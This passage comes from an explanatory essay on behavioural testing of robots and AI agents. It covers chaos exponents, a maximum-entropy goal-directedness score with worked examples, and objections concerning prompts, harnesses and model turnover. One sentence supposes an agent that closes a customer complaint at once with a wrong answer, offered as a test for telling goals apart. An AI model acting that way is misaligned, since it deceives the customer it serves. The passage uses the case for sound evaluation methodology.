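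This is useful for debugging. Suppose a simulated robot starts within 1 cm of where the real one did, and after five seconds the two are a metre apart. With λ at 0.2, the different starting points account for less than 3 cm of that. The simulator probably has something else wrong, such as the friction of the floor. After 30 seconds, the same gap would be almost useless as evidence of a fault, because the different starting points alone could produce it.

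A robot with a positive exponent can still be predictable in some respects. Nobody can say where it will be in ten minutes, but a long record may show reliably that it spends a third of its time near the door and passes the charger at least once an hour. Many requirements are about facts like these. Similarly, weather forecasters can't predict rain for a particular day next spring, but they know roughly how much will fall that season.

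The method needs a long record under stable conditions, since random wheel slip can look like chaos in a short one. It also needs a meaningful measure of the distance between two situations, and there isn't an obvious one for language-model agents. If two agents open different files, for example, nobody knows how to measure how far apart that puts them. It is easier to count how many steps two runs share before they diverge.

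### Scoring a supposed goal

People often predict what a machine will do by assuming it has a goal, as in Dennett's intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing uniformly among the available actions.

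To calculate it, we need to know what an agent with that goal would do. Agents make mistakes, so we shouldn't assume perfect play. The measure allows for every level of competence and, at each level, uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding assumptions. For a single decision, this gives

p(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / (sum of e^(β × U(b)) over all available actions b)

Here p(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and U(a) is how good that action is for the supposed goal. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent nearly always picks the best one. We choose the β that fits the agent's actual behaviour best. The score is then

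G = (average of ln p over the actions the agent took) + ln n

where n is the number of available actions. The last term is there because uniform guessing gives each action a probability of 1/n.

Suppose an agent can move in four directions, only one of which brings it closer to a goal. It takes that move nine times in ten, and each of the others equally often. We set U to 1 for the move towards the goal and 0 for the rest. The best fit is β = 3.3, which gives probabilities of 0.9 for the goalward move and 0.033 for each of the others. Then

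G = 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.033 + ln 4 ≈ 0.95

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Over ten such moves, the agent scores about 9.5 nats, so its sequence of moves is typically about 13,500 times more probable given the goal than under guessing. An agent that never strayed would score ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move.

MacDermott and colleagues use a simpler case, a mouse that goes left or right and finds the cheese 80% of the time. This mouse scores 0.19, and a perfect mouse scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. There is less to predict with two options than with four, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

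The measure compares a goal's predictions with guessing, which is a weak baseline. In the empty room, the grid robot's quickest way from its start to the charger is to turn right and move down four cells, but it goes the long way round and takes 14 steps. The goal of reaching the charger quickly correctly predicts ten of those steps, which is better than guessing, but the rule "move if the cell ahead is free, otherwise turn right" predicts all 14.

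Even a high score does not single out one goal. Trivially, doubling every value of U or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged. A more practical problem arises when an agent's actions affect its final goal only through some intermediate result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent then appears at least as directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final goal. For example, if a vacuum cleaner can reach its charger only through one doorway, its movements may fit "get to the doorway" just as well as "get to the charger".

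A narrower goal can predict an agent's behaviour better than its real goal does. In one experiment, the researchers had an agent cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares, beside a cliff and in gusts of wind, to reach a goal area. They enlarged the area from one square to four and gave the agent the best possible policy each time. Its score for the real goal fell, because an agent is more likely to reach an easier goal by accident. When they let a program search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach those particular squares" predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did.

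Different goals can also produce the same behaviour in the situations a tester has recorded. An agent would pay a small, justified refund whether its goal was to satisfy the customer or to close the complaint quickly. To tell the goals apart, the tester needs a behavioural test in which they lead to different actions, such as a complaint that the agent can close at once with a wrong answer.

The score also depends on what we choose to measure. If we allow goals about the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can say its goal is to act that way. Scoring a language model by the text it writes therefore reveals little. A low score may only mean that the agent's goal involved something nobody measured. The researchers tested the calculation only on small grids and say it may be impractical for large problems.

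### Objections and replies

A biologist who describes how gulls behave can expect next year's gulls to behave the same way, but AI companies replace their models within months. The models in the September 2025 shopping experiment already have successors. Related models may also behave differently. GPT-4.1 Nano overwhelmingly preferred the first product, but the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini had no significant preference in the same trials.

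A test of machine behaviour remains useful after its results for a particular model are out of date. A company can run the same 1,500 trials on each new version overnight, which no one could do with human volunteers, and the series of results may be more interesting than any single result. Models from several companies strongly favoured higher ratings, so some tendencies may be general. Researchers will have to repeat the same tests over several generations of models to find out which.

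Prompts and harnesses change the results too. Labels had almost no effect on the shopping agents when the prompt stated that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but the agents chose the labelled product nearly every time when it stated that the user valued them highly. In the basket game, showing models examples of how people had played made some of them uncover cells more like people do, but they remained more sensitive than people to defaults and suggestions.

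A defender can answer that the harness is part of the agent, so the model alone was never the right thing to study. Cherep, Singh and Maes want to study the agent together with its environment. Including the harness and environment is right, but it narrows the findings. "GPT-5 follows labels" becomes "GPT-5 follows labels with this harness and this prompt". Ten prompts, three harnesses and four combinations of other settings make 120 versions, and testing each with 1,500 trials would take 180,000 runs. Drawing a prompt, a harness and the other settings at random for each trial takes fewer runs. The average result then applies to the whole range of versions, and the spread shows how much the result depends on the prompt, harness and settings.

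A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Psychologists explain many human biases by limited attention and memory. A person may trust a "best seller" label to avoid reading two long descriptions, but an agent can read both in a moment. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents show human-like biases without these limits, and suspect that the biases come from training.

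Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated the mental abilities of animals. In the nineteenth century, George Romanes interpreted animals' behaviour by imagining what he would do in their place. C. Lloyd Morgan replied that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one explains its behaviour. More recently, Frans de Waal warned against concluding that an animal lacks an ability because it failed a badly designed test. An agent's harness can likewise lead researchers to underestimate the agent, for instance if it discards the notes the agent needs for a memory test.

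Testers can avoid much of this difficulty if they claim only that a result predicts other behaviour. They can check whether agents that avoid risky purchases also avoid risky investments, as Cherep, Singh and Maes suggest, without deciding whether an agent "has" a trait such as caution. If the agents don't avoid both, the shopping test measures something specific to shopping. The 2025 experiment covered only shopping, so it can't show whether the behaviour carries over to investing.

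The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so observation alone cannot establish which one is at work. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* reports that artificial fish developed social behaviour through trial-and-error learning with a built-in reward. The paper adds that this shows such learning is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, since other learning algorithms might have had the same result. Real fish may therefore learn in some other way.

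Experiments narrow down the rules a machine might be following, as the box did for the grid robot, but they can't exclude every alternative. Interpretability can help by looking for the mechanism that a behavioural test suggests, and Cherep, Singh and Maes expect the two to work best together. How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on who is asking. The nurse can't tell from her trays whether the robot has a low laser or a low camera, and she doesn't need to, but the engineer who orders the replacement part will have to open the robot to find out.
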